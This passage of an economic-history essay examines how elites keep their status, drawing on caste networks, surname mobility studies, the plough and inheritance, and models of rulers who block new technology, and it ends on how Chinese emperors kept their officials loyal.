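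People may also stay in their caste because it is useful to them. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey, 2026) describes how caste networks find jobs for their members, lend to them and insure them. After India opened its economy in 1991, schooling in English became much more valuable in Bombay. The share of working-class girls in English-language schools rose from 13 to 40 per cent during the decade, but the share of boys rose only from 20 to 35 per cent. Castes had long controlled particular men's trades, and a boy who left for office work weakened the network that found jobs for the others. Losing such a network is a large part of d.

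The gains people forgo can also be large. High castes traditionally avoid sharing water with low castes. In a study of 120 northern villages that Hoff and Pandey cite, low-caste farmers had yields 45 per cent higher where the owners of irrigation water were also low-caste. The villages may have differed in other ways, but if even half the gap is due to caste, water owners and farmers were both passing up profitable trades every season.

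Fear of the neighbours may be only part of the explanation. In a field experiment, labourers were less willing to accept a day's work if it included even ten minutes on a task associated with another caste, especially a lower one. Hoff and Pandey think caste shapes how people see themselves, which Akerlof's model leaves out. A man who would feel degraded by mending shoes will avoid it even if nobody threatens to punish him.

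### A class order that begins by accident

Akerlof took the rules as given and didn't explain why one group rather than another ranks highest. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a society that starts with no rules. Two agents meet and each demands 30, 50 or 70 per cent of some property. If the demands total 100 per cent or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

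| Own demand | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of the property that an agent receives*

Each agent remembers what its last m opponents demanded, expects the next demand to come from the same mix, and makes the demand that would earn it the most on average. With a small probability, ε, it demands something at random instead. If all the agents look alike, the only norm that can perpetuate itself is that everybody demands half. The society can also get stuck for a very long time in a quarrelsome state, in which some agents demand 70, others demand 30, and much of the property goes to waste.

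The researchers then marked half the agents dark and half light. The marks had no effect on ability, but each agent kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. With 100 agents, a memory of 20 and ε at 0.2, one run settled into a class order after 225 periods. Agents of the same colour split everything equally, but when the colours met, dark agents demanded 70 and light agents 30. Every agent was making its best choice, given its experience. Other random starting memories led to equality between the colours, or to a dark elite whose members shared equally with each other, above a light group whose members often failed to agree.

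Such an order lasts because a light agent who expects a demand for 70 gets 30 by giving way and nothing by holding out for half. It has no reason to ask for 50 until at least 12 of its last 20 dark opponents have demanded less than 70. At ε = 0.2, a dark agent departs from 70 about 13 per cent of the time, since a third of random demands are for 70 anyway. The chance of 12 or more departures in 20 meetings is roughly 1 in 700,000. With a memory of 10, six departures are enough, and the chance is about 1 in 1,400. If the memory stays at 20 but ε is halved to 0.1, the chance drops below 1 in a billion. Change is slower in a larger population, because one light agent who holds out for half gets nothing until many dark agents have learned to expect it.

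Axtell and colleagues measured waiting times only for unmarked agents leaving the quarrelsome state. With 10 agents and ε at 0.1, reaching equality took more than 100,000 periods when agents remembered 13 opponents. The wait grew exponentially with memory and with population, and also lengthened as errors became rarer. The class order was more durable. Even with 10 agents of each colour and a memory of 10, the society left it too rarely for the researchers to collect statistics. They calculated that equal sharing is the more likely state in the very long run if errors are rare and memories long, but agents could need a million bargains to reach it.

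These waiting times shouldn't be applied to a country of millions. The model pairs agents at random from the whole society, and Axtell and colleagues acknowledge that if people deal mostly with their neighbours, a small district can change its norm and population size matters much less. The agents also keep no property between bargains and never die, so the simulation describes inheritance only if children learn their elders' expectations. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, reworked the model with a more elaborate account of learning, and found that the revised model strengthened and preserved existing discrimination but did not create classes. The bargaining model therefore explains how a class order survives more convincingly than how it starts.

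### Two thousand years of marrying within caste

In India today 95 per cent of marriages are within a caste, according to Hoff and Pandey, although only 17 per cent of men still work in their caste's traditional occupation. Marriage within caste seems to have changed less than any other part of the caste system, and DNA can be used to estimate how old the practice is.

Most Indians descend from two ancient populations, one related to the peoples of Central Asia, the Middle East and Europe, and the other with no close relatives outside the subcontinent. When two populations mix, their first descendants inherit long unbroken stretches of DNA from each. These stretches get shorter with every generation, so their length shows how long ago the mixing happened. In 2013 the geneticist Priya Moorjani and colleagues applied this method to 73 groups from across the subcontinent and dated the mixture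 to between about 1,900 and 4,200 years ago. They concluded that marriage afterwards became rare even between neighbouring groups, although distant populations had previously intermarried.

The more recent of those dates is about 66 generations ago, if a generation is 29 years. If 5 per cent of marriages in every generation since then had brought in an outsider, outsiders would have made up 2.5 per cent of the parents each time, and only 19 per cent of a caste's ancestry (0.975^66) would go back to its original members. With 1 per cent of marriages, the figure would be 72 per cent. Castes that remain genetically distinct from their neighbours were probably much stricter about marrying within the caste in the past than Indians are now.

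The main weakness of the method is that it dates the last substantial mixing, which need not be when anyone adopted a rule against it, since distance and language also keep people apart. *Y-STR Haplogroup Diversity in the Jat Population Reveals Several Different Ancient Origins* cites one study that puts the start of marriage within the upper castes about 70 generations ago and another that puts it much later, around the time of foreign invasions of the north. Seventy generations could mean 1,600 years or 2,000, depending on the length of a generation. The picture of two original populations is also simplified, because *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* explains that both were themselves mixtures. These problems don't show that the custom is recent. But genetic evidence can show who married whom without showing their rank, and a caste could have kept to itself for two thousand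 years while rising or falling in rank.

### Surnames and family fortunes

To find out whether the same families stayed on top, researchers need to follow status down the generations. The usual starting point is a simple equation:

child's status = b × parent's status + luck

Status here means distance above or below the average, and b is the share of it that a child inherits. Comparisons of fathers' and sons' incomes usually put b between 0.2 and 0.5. At that rate, most advantages would disappear within three generations.

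Gregory Clark, the economic historian who compiled the English wage series, argued in *The Son Also Rises* (2014) that b is really about 0.75, and that it is similar in countries as different as Sweden, England and China. Clark followed rare surnames over many generations and measured how over-represented they were among doctors, students at Oxford and Cambridge, and other elites. At 0.75, an advantage takes about 72 years to halve. Clark argues that studies of income give lower figures because income is a noisy sign of a family's underlying status. A well-connected son, for example, may choose to be a badly paid scholar. If only half the variation in income reflects underlying status, the correlation between fathers' and sons' incomes is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.38. Between grandfathers and grandsons it is 0.75² × 0.5, or 0.28, which is twice the 0.14 predicted by squaring 0.38. Averaging over everyone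 with the same surname cancels much of the noise.

Averaging by surname may also capture effects that parents did not pass to their children. People who share a rare surname often share a religion, a region or an ethnic group, and if outsiders discriminate against the whole group, its average status will change slowly even when individual families rise and fall quickly. The economist Gary Solon made this criticism and pointed out that studies that link individual grandparents to their grandchildren often find less persistence. Clark's 0.75 is best read as an estimate for groups and is probably too high for a typical family.

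Florence has the longest record. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) used surnames to link well-documented residents of the city in 1427 to people living there in 2011. They found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that people whose presumed ancestors earned ten times as much earn about 10 per cent more today. The link was stronger for property. VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?* reports that Florentines are also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, goldsmiths, or doctors and pharmacists if people with their surname did the same work in 1427.

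An advantage of 10 per cent is small, but about twenty generations separate the two dates. If b had been 0.5 throughout, the elasticity would be about one in a million. A constant b would have to be 0.85 to leave an elasticity of 0.04. Barone and Mocetti suggest that there was almost no mobility before industrialisation and that grandparents have some influence beyond what parents pass on.

People who share a surname with a medieval banker are not necessarily his descendants. False matches should mostly weaken the measured link, so the true link may be stronger. The study could also overstate the link, because it includes only families that neither died out nor left Florence, and these may be the ones that kept their money. Barone and Mocetti checked for both problems and the result held. A true descendant's family tree has around a million places for ancestors that far back, and the surname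 follows the line to only one of them. That a link can still be measured along this one line suggests that prosperous families also married each other.

The Chinese state tried to end inherited rank by force. The Communists confiscated land around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 targeted the old elite's access to education. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) combined archives from that period with modern censuses and household surveys, and found that the campaigns sharply narrowed the gaps between families at first. Yet the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16 per cent more than other people and have had over 11 per cent more years of schooling. Since the families had lost their land, Alesina and colleagues attribute the recovery to knowledge and values taught at home and to ties among relatives. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again*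 gives the example of Huang, whose father inherited nothing and never went to school. Huang collected rubbish as a child, won a place at a leading university and founded the retailer GOME Electronics.

Many landlords were killed, so the grandchildren in the surveys descend from survivors, who may have been unusually adaptable or well connected. The effects of upbringing and kinship are also hard to separate, since the same relatives provide both. The 16 per cent gap is also modest. The old landlords lived on rent from tenant farmers, while their grandchildren mostly have somewhat better jobs.

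### Land, inheritance and power

Families can pass on an advantage without land, but lasting inequality appeared long after they first had something to pass on. *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato 2024) reviews the archaeology of western Eurasia between 11,700 and 5,300 years ago. Large differences in wealth appeared among hunter-gatherers and early farmers, but they were rare and soon disappeared. Inequality became lasting at least four thousand years after farming began. This timing counts against any theory that cereals were enough to produce hierarchy, because people in the region had been growing and storing wheat and barley throughout that time.

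Bowles and Fochesato argue that early farmers actively prevented fortunes from forming. *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality* (Bowles 2026) lists customs such as eating in public, storing food in common, burying the dead without dynastic display, and destroying productive property so that nobody could bequeath it. This part of the argument is the most speculative, because archaeologists have to infer the purpose of such customs from physical remains.

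The ox-drawn plough, which spread around 3000 BC, made those customs harder to maintain. A family with hoes can cultivate only as much land as it has hands for, so its prosperity depends on strength and skill, which die with their owners. A family with oxen can work several times as much, and land becomes the thing worth having. Land outlives its owner. In the equation for status, the plough raised b, and the effect on inequality is large even if luck stays the same. When luck has a variance of σ² in each generation, the variance of wealth settles at

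σ² / (1 − b²)

Raising b from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the variance of fortunes from 1.1σ² to 5.3σ², so their standard deviation more than doubles. The time an advantage takes to halve rises from about 17 years to about 200.

Inheritance can also break up an estate. A couple with 40 acres and two children leaves 20 acres to each. If each child marries someone who also inherits 20 acres, both new households have 40. If they and their descendants marry people without land, the holding halves each generation and falls to 1.25 acres after five. Marriage rules therefore protect property as well as rank, unless a family leaves everything to the eldest son, as many European landowners did.

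A large inheritance is worth little if the neighbours can seize it or kill the oxen. Bowles and Fochesato therefore give a central part to early states, in which a small elite gained enough power to defend its wealth and later to exploit slaves. The plough and the state arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from archaeology how much each contributed to inequality. Bowles says in Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5000-year-old technology, politics, and culture led to modern wealth inequality* that labour-saving technologies such as AI could raise inequality again, depending on whether economic elites gain more political power and more control of the machines.

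The later evidence is consistent with these causes having different effects. Members of Indian castes have kept marrying within their caste under very different rulers, so neighbours and relatives can keep groups apart with little help from the state. Wide gaps in wealth seem to last only when the elite also holds land and political power. After the Chinese Communists took both from the landlords, the landlords' families regained an advantage within two generations through upbringing and connections, but they did not regain their estates.

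## When rulers blocked new technology

Families that owe their position to land have reason to dislike factories and railways, which make land less important. If they also govern, they may be able to keep the new technology out. It is less obvious why they would want to, since a richer country can pay more tax, and a ruler who already taxes farmers could presumably tax factory owners too.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that rulers who block new technology fear losing power more than losing revenue. Innovation can make a ruler easier to remove even as it makes the country richer, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him after he loses power. They call this the political replacement effect.

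Innovation might weaken a ruler by enriching his rivals, as industry enriched merchants and manufacturers in the nineteenth century. It may also make unrest harder to predict. Suppose three of a kingdom's twelve provinces are restive and the king has twelve regiments. If he knows which three, he can station four regiments in each. If new industries have moved the discontent to places he can't foresee, he has to spread his army evenly, one regiment per province. If a revolt in a restive province succeeds 5 per cent of the time against four regiments and 20 per cent against one, his risk of losing power to at least one revolt rises from 14 to 49 per cent. Finally, a ruler who has survived for years is probably well suited to the conditions he has faced and may be less suited to new ones.

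### A model of the ruler's choice

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler decides whether to allow an innovation that would raise output by a fraction x and costs nothing to adopt. The citizens then learn what it would cost to remove him and decide whether to do it. The cost depends partly on luck. As a share of output, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in these ranges:

- from μ − 0.5 to μ + 0.5 if he has innovated
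- from γμ − 0.5 to γμ + 0.5 if he has not

The symbols μ and γ have new meanings here. The incumbency advantage μ measures entrenchment, or how hard it is to remove those in power. The erosion factor γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage innovation destroys. The cost of replacing a ruler can be negative, because citizens may gain by removing an incompetent one.

This example sets γ = 1.5 and assumes for now that citizens remove a ruler only when the cost of doing so is negative. With no incumbency advantage (μ = 0), a ruler's chance of removal is 0.5 whether or not he innovates. At μ = 0.3, it is 0.05 if he refuses and 0.2 if he innovates. At μ = 0.5, it is zero in both cases. So far, innovation raises the risk of removal only for a ruler with an intermediate incumbency advantage.

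Citizens also react to a refusal. Any successor will adopt the innovation on taking power, so citizens who keep a ruler who refuses it give up a gain of x. They therefore remove him whenever the cost is less than x, which adds x to his risk. The ruler compares his chance of survival if he refuses with his chance if he innovates, multiplied by 1 + x because he would then be taxing a larger output. He innovates if

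(1 + x) × (0.5 + μ) ≥ 0.5 + γμ − x

where neither chance of survival can exceed 1. The table shows the result for an innovation that raises output by 5 per cent.

| Incumbency advantage μ | Risk of removal if he refuses | Risk if he innovates | Value of refusing | Value of innovating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.525 | Innovate |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.630 | Innovate |
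| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.735 | Block |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.840 | Block |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.945 | Block |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.050 | Innovate |

A ruler who faces strong competition innovates because the citizens will probably replace him if he doesn't. A fully secure ruler innovates because he will collect the extra tax whatever happens. Rulers in between, with a μ between about 0.17 and 0.45, block the innovation because they have a good chance of keeping power and innovating would reduce it. The case of the fully secure ruler matters for the later question of rulers whom AI protects.

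The ruler's decision also depends on the size of the gain. At μ = 0.3, the ruler blocks any innovation worth less than 8.3 per cent of output and allows anything better. With γ at 1.5, no ruler would block a gain of more than about 11 per cent, whatever the value of μ. The model can explain opposition to something as valuable as industrialisation only if innovation is much more destabilising than assumed here, or if rulers have more to lose than their taxes.

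Technology still improves under rulers who block it, but only when one of them loses power. The ruler at μ = 0.3 in the table loses power in one period out of ten, and each successor innovates on arrival before starting to block in turn.

### The spoils of office and the threat of invasion

Many rulers also had income that did not grow with technology, such as rents and labour services from serfs. In an extended version of the model, the ruler receives a fixed amount of such income, R, for as long as he holds power. Innovation doesn't increase R, but it makes him more likely to lose it.

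At μ = 0.3, a ruler who lives on taxes alone would accept an innovation worth 10 per cent. A ruler who values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's will block it once R exceeds about four-fifths of his tax revenue. Acemoglu and Robinson add that educated workers gain more from new industry, so a ruler who blocks it gives up more tax revenue when workers are educated. But education may also help people organise against him, which gives him a reason not to provide it.

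In this version, blocking can end. Output rises slowly as rulers fall and their successors innovate, while R stays the same. Tax revenue may eventually become large enough relative to R that sitting rulers also prefer to innovate.

A foreign threat also makes a ruler more willing to innovate. Suppose a stronger neighbour may invade, and a country's chance of holding out is proportional to its output. An innovation that raises output by 6 per cent would then raise a 50 per cent chance to 53 per cent. For the ruler at μ = 0.3, innovating is worth 1.06 × 0.8 × 0.53, or 0.449, and refusing is worth 0.89 × 0.5, or 0.445. He innovates, although he would have refused if the country had been safe. The smallest gain he will accept falls from 8.3 to 5.7 per cent. The change is modest, but real armies depended far more on some technologies, such as railways and ironworks, than on output in general.

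### Industrialisation in Europe and America

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to the nineteenth century, when other countries could copy Britain's machines. They use the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head.

| Country | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 21 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 15 | 85 |
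| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

*Industrial output per head (Britain in 1900 = 100)*

Acemoglu and Robinson use the United States as their example of strong competition. In a longer draft of the paper (2000), they note that 50 to 80 per cent of white men in the colonies could vote just before independence, compared with 10 to 15 per cent of men in Britain. Politicians who had to win elections subsidised railways.

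Britain is their example of a country with a secure elite. Landowners dominated Parliament, and the House of Lords protected their interests until the early twentieth century. They extended the vote in stages, in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and kept much of their influence. They also had less to lose than landowners further east, because serfdom had disappeared in Britain long before and many of them had money in trade. They did little to bring about the Industrial Revolution but did not resist it.

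Prussia was the largest German state. Its landed nobles, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east in the first half of the nineteenth century because they feared socialism, and its officials distrusted the railways. Attitudes changed in the 1850s, after the revolutions of 1848 frightened landowners and industrialists into an alliance. The constitution of the German Empire later gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough to block most laws the Junkers disliked, and tariffs protected the price of their grain.

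Acemoglu and Robinson consider the Junkers secure from the 1850s. The dates fit only roughly, because the Empire was founded in 1871 and the tariffs came later, when industrialisation was well under way. These protections may explain why the Junkers kept tolerating industry, but not why they first accepted it.

The evidence of fear is much more direct in the two eastern empires. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria had no steam line until after he died in 1835. High officials wanted to keep the population on the land because they thought factory workers spread revolutionary ideas. Policy changed only after the revolution of 1848, when the government freed the peasants and began to promote industry.

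Tsar Nicholas I ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, and his finance minister objected that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". A short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and one from St Petersburg to Moscow, which Nicholas himself ordered, opened in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore exaggerate when they write that Russia built only one line during his reign, but it did have very few railways for its size. After Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56, Alexander II freed the serfs, reformed the courts and built railways on a large scale. The old fears of unrest proved reasonable when industrial workers went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and a revolution broke out in 1905.

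These statements show that some rulers opposed industry for political reasons. They are weaker evidence that entrenchment determined which rulers did so. Acemoglu and Robinson have no independent measure of entrenchment, so it would be easy to classify rulers as secure because they allowed factories and as partly secure because they didn't. The British aristocracy gave up its monopoly of power in the same decades in which they classify it as secure, and the revolutions of 1848 shook Germany as badly as Austria. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and ask for proper statistical tests.

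Bairoch's figures also fit the theory only loosely. Austria-Hungary's industrial output per head rose by more than half between 1800 and 1860, mostly under governments that supposedly blocked industry. In 1913 Russia and Japan had the same industrial output per head, at 20 on Bairoch's index. An earlier draft of Acemoglu and Robinson's paper listed Japan among the countries that industrialised rapidly, but the published version lists it among those that lagged.

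### Japan before and after 1853

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa government had severely restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the restrictions as a way to stay in power, since trade could have made the great lords, some of whom had their own armies, rich enough to challenge the shogun. Japanese incomes still rose slowly under the restrictions, as described earlier, but Japan had no modern industry when Perry arrived.

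Japan's leaders already knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War, which ended in 1842. After Perry's visit, they began to build up industry for defence, before the Meiji government replaced the shogun in 1868. The historian Philip Curtin, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, thought the two sides in the civil war were so alike that either would probably have followed similar policies. The policy changed before the regime did, which is good evidence for the effect of a foreign threat.

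The new rulers also industrialised in a way that protected their own power. They abolished the lords' domains, left much of industry to a few wealthy families who worked closely with the government, and adopted a constitution based on Prussia's, with an upper house largely reserved for the elite. In the model's terms, they increased μ while they innovated.

China had met the same threat a decade earlier and responded much less. Its government promoted some modern enterprises, but it confined foreign businesses to the treaty ports and kept them out of mining and railway building. Industrial output per head fell from 4 to 3 between 1860 and 1913. A foreign threat is therefore not enough to make a ruler modernise. The model can explain the difference only if we assume that the Qing court had more to fear from change at home than Japan's leaders did.

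### Were emperors and sultans secure?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the emperors and sultans who blocked new technology were less secure than they looked. In their model, a fully entrenched elite would have welcomed it. The historian Karl Wittfogel had argued instead that societies like these stagnated because their elites were too entrenched, and their rulers did appear to have more power than any European king. But the Qing emperors were Manchus ruling a Chinese majority, and they faced repeated disorder. They stored huge quantities of grain for bad harvests, partly to keep the peace.

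Ottoman sultans could be deposed, and sometimes killed. Selim III, who took the throne in 1789, began reforming the military and taxes in 1792, largely because he feared Russia. His reforms threatened the janissaries, an old and privileged infantry corps, as well as the religious judges and the great landholders. In 1807 they deposed him, with a ruling from the chief religious authority that made the deposition lawful. Mahmud II resumed the reforms in 1826, after further defeats in war, and succeeded because he crushed the janissaries.

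Selim's fall is probably the clearest example of a ruler who lost power because he tried to modernise. It differs from the European cases because the tsars feared the workers and manufacturers whom industry would create, while Selim's enemies were established groups that stood to lose from reform. He was reforming an army and a tax system, so his fall shows that change was dangerous, but not that the sultans blocked new machines.

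### Protecting income rather than power

In an older group of theories, the people who block new technology are those who would lose income from it. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, developed the idea at length in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, turned it into a model in which ordinary voters choose stagnation. People live for three periods, and anyone who works with the same technology for two periods can manage it in the third, for higher pay. Managers of an old technology earn more when many young people work under them, so they and those training to join them vote to ban new technology. Young people, and older people who never specialised, have no such skills to protect and vote for growth.

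If the three generations are the same size, the young make up a third of the voters, and a ban needs the votes of more than three-quarters of everyone else. Whether that happens depends on the mix of skills the economy starts with, so one country can grow permanently while another with the same opportunities stagnates permanently. A later version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), produces a long cycle instead. Successful innovators gain enough influence to get the next technology banned, and growth resumes only as they leave the economy.

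Parente and Prescott, in *Monopoly rights*, consider groups of workers or other suppliers with the exclusive right to serve every firm that uses a particular production process. In their model, abolishing such monopolies could roughly triple a country's output without extra labour or capital. For comparison, the OECD estimated that monopoly power in Mexican telecommunications cost the country 1.8 per cent of GDP a year between 2005 and 2009, but this estimate covers only one industry and omits what firms spend on defending their position.

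Acemoglu and Robinson object that a group powerful enough to block an innovation could allow it and take a share of the gains, as long as it kept its power. Expecting to lose income is therefore not a sufficient reason to block an innovation. British landowners accepted industrialisation even though it lowered the value of their land, and the Junkers used their power to obtain tariffs that offset much of their loss.

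This argument is convincing about rulers but less so about guilds or trade unions, which may be able to obstruct a machine but can't tax the factories that use it. Printers, for example, delayed computerised typesetting for years to protect their skills, though they had no power over the state to lose. Krusell and Ríos-Rull assume that governments can't commit to compensating the losers, which is often realistic. The two kinds of theory are therefore compatible, since workers may resist a machine to protect their wages and a king may resist it to stay in power.

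In *Rents and economic development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) still argue that elites choose bad institutions to strengthen their power as well as to enrich themselves. But they now add that elites create institutions that give most people economic opportunities only when the rest of society forces them to. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier model, in which a sufficiently secure ruler willingly adopts innovations, including reforms such as secure property rights.

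### Printing presses, treasure fleets and guns

Some of the most famous stories of blocked technology are much less certain than the Austrian and Russian cases. In one, Ottoman sultans banned printing around 1500 and so kept their empire ignorant for two centuries. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces this story to a rumour among early modern Europeans, which Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century and historians repeated in the twentieth. Schwartz concludes that the surviving sources do not support a ban (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023).

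Europeans at the time offered other explanations. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces one early account, which says that the Turks thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. It also says that they rejected public clocks because clocks would weaken the authority of the muezzins, who called people to prayer. Such concerns would give religious officials a motive, but the account describes a reluctance to print, not a sultan's order.

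In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III approved a Turkish press in Istanbul, run by the scholar İbrahim Müteferrika. Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing. The press closed in the 1740s, and Turkish and Arabic printing did not begin in earnest until the 19th century. If readers and scribes had little use for printed books, that could explain the delay without a ban. A printer may still have needed the sultan's permission, which could have discouraged others from trying, but this is a much weaker claim than that a ban caused the delay.

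The end of the Ming voyages is also a poor example, because cancelling an expensive state project is not the same as preventing subjects from using a technology. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven enormous fleets through the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa, and then the court stopped sending them. The government had paid for the fleets, largely for prestige and tribute, while it also had to defend the northern frontier against the Mongols.

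The Ming ban on private overseas trade fits the theory better, because rich merchants with their own ships could have become dangerous rivals. The first Ming emperor introduced the ban decades before the voyages, and it lasted almost two hundred years. But officials were also trying to control piracy, and many merchants evaded the ban by smuggling.

The Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms in Japan but did not abolish them. Portuguese traders had brought guns to the country in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The shoguns limited gunmaking to workshops they could supervise, perhaps because they feared rebellion. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the idea that Japan returned to the sword, but the lords kept guns in their arsenals, and farmers used them to frighten wild boar away from crops. Japanese guns improved little in this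 period, but there was also little demand for better ones, because Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s.

### Before there were factories to block

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that a better technology already exists and that a country can adopt it for free. That was nearly true of railways in 1840, when an Austrian emperor could learn about them from Britain. But for most of the preceding two thousand years, no country had steam engines or mechanised factories, so rulers had none to block. Blocking can explain why some countries were slow to copy Britain, but it cannot by itself explain why no country had industrialised earlier.

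Bairoch's figures support this distinction. In 1750 industrial output per head on his index was 10 in Britain, 8 in China and Germany, 7 in Austria-Hungary and Japan, and 6 in Russia. The gaps were small even though these countries had very different governments. By 1913 output per head ranged from 3 to 115. What rulers did to technology before 1750 had therefore made little difference to how industrial their countries were.

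Official hostility did not always prevent change, either. The historian Christopher Hill described English governments of the early seventeenth century as hostile or indifferent to industrial advance, suspicious of newly rich capitalists and eager to keep workers in their places. Yet English productivity began its long rise around then. Governments with few officials found it harder to enforce laws against change than to pass them.

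Rulers could also have slowed invention without banning anything. A merchant who expects officials to seize a profitable workshop will not build it. The historian John Fairbank thought that Chinese law gave private property little protection against the state. If so, fear of confiscation might have discouraged experiments for centuries, but inventions that nobody made are very hard to measure. Chinese farmers kept raising their yields, so if fear of the state held China back, it probably did more damage in mines and workshops than in the fields.

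## How rulers kept officials loyal and survived succession

Sultan Selim III lost his throne to his own infantry and judges, and most rulers who fell to domestic enemies fell to their own soldiers and officials. No king could collect taxes, guard a frontier and put down riots by himself, so he had to arm and pay others who might turn on him. Modern dictators have the same problem. Most exits from office in authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 broke the constitution, and *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) cites a count in which members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those. Automated soldiers and officials could one day end rulers' dependence on people who might overthrow them.

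### Why armed elites kept the peace

*Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, gives an influential general answer. They start with a country where many lords have armed followers and nobody is strong enough to disarm them all. The lords agree to respect one another's privileges, such as land, tolls and monopolies, and to keep everyone else out. This exclusion makes the privileges valuable, and fighting would destroy much of that value, so each lord has a reason to stay peaceful. North and colleagues call this a limited access order and think almost every state before the nineteenth century was one.

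Suppose two lords split 200 a year from their privileges equally. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 160. If the lords are equally strong, each can expect 80 from a war, so both prefer to keep 100 in peace. If one becomes strong enough to win 70 per cent of the time, he can expect 112 from a war and will attack unless his share rises. The weaker lord can expect 48 from a war, so any division that gives the stronger lord between 112 and 152 keeps the peace.

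The bargain fails if the lords' shares don't keep up with changes in their strength. It is also fragile when war does little damage. If fighting destroyed only 5 per cent of the income, the stronger lord's share would have to fall between 133 and 143, and the two lords could easily misjudge that range. A weaker lord may also fight now because he expects his rival to spend a larger share on more soldiers and then try to take the rest. If the privileges depend on a king's personal promise, they may lapse when he dies.

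The theory is hard to test on any one war, because nobody can measure what the lords would have accepted. But it explains why a ruler might tolerate monopolies and tax exemptions that cost him revenue.

### Officials with no base of their own

Chinese emperors went furthest in replacing powerful families with officials who depended on the throne. *Rock, Scissors, Paper* (Ma, 2011) explains that the great families who once held the high posts could depose or even murder an emperor who acted against their interests. Under the Tang dynasty, officials who represented the aristocracy could veto the emperor's edicts.

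Examinations replaced birth as the main route into office. They had county, provincial and national stages, and most male commoners could enter them. The government moved officials to a new post every three to five years and barred them from serving in their home county. The Song also relied on a paid standing army, whereas earlier military governors had often lived off their own tax-exempt land. A magistrate who wanted to rebel would have had few local allies and no army. The first Ming emperor later abolished the post of chancellor, whose holder had once shared final decisions with earlier emperors.

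The examinations also gave people who never held office a reason to support the system, because anyone who earned a degree joined the gentry and received tax and legal privileges for life. Sng (2011), in *Size and Dynastic Decline*, reports that in the early nineteenth century there were slightly more than a million degree-holders but only 20,000 official posts. Commoner families produced half of the holders of the highest degree under the Ming and 37 per cent under the Qing. Sng suggests that by this measure late imperial China looks more like an open access order than a limited one, but that seems too generous, since the gentry and their families were only 1.3 per cent of the population and the state also sold degrees. Entry to the elite was fairly open, but its privileges were still valuable because few people had them.

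The Tang official Liu Zongyuan, who died in 819, observed that rebels had come from the common people, hereditary principalities and military commands, but never from the appointed officials who ran the prefectures. Ma calls this the insurrection test. In a later example from the early Qing, the Manchus relied on Chinese generals to conquer the south, and these generals built up power bases there and revolted. The Kangxi emperor defeated them in the early 1680s and put their territories under ordinary officials. From the Song onwards, usurpation by members of the elite became extremely rare.

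These measures did not protect emperors from peasants or foreign armies. By one count that Ma uses, a single ruler controlled all of China proper for only 935 of the 2,135 years after the first unification. Periods of division became shorter after the tenth century, but the examinations don't fully explain this, because some of the reunifications were Mongol and Manchu conquests.

### The price of loyal officials in a large country

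An official with no local power could still rob the people he governed. Qing China had about 1,500 counties, each under one magistrate, and by 1850 the average county had nearly 300,000 people. When rebels captured the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to travel the 1,000 kilometres to Beijing. Superiors reviewed each magistrate every three years. The court also had 56 censors in the provinces to report wrongdoing, or one for every 27 counties.

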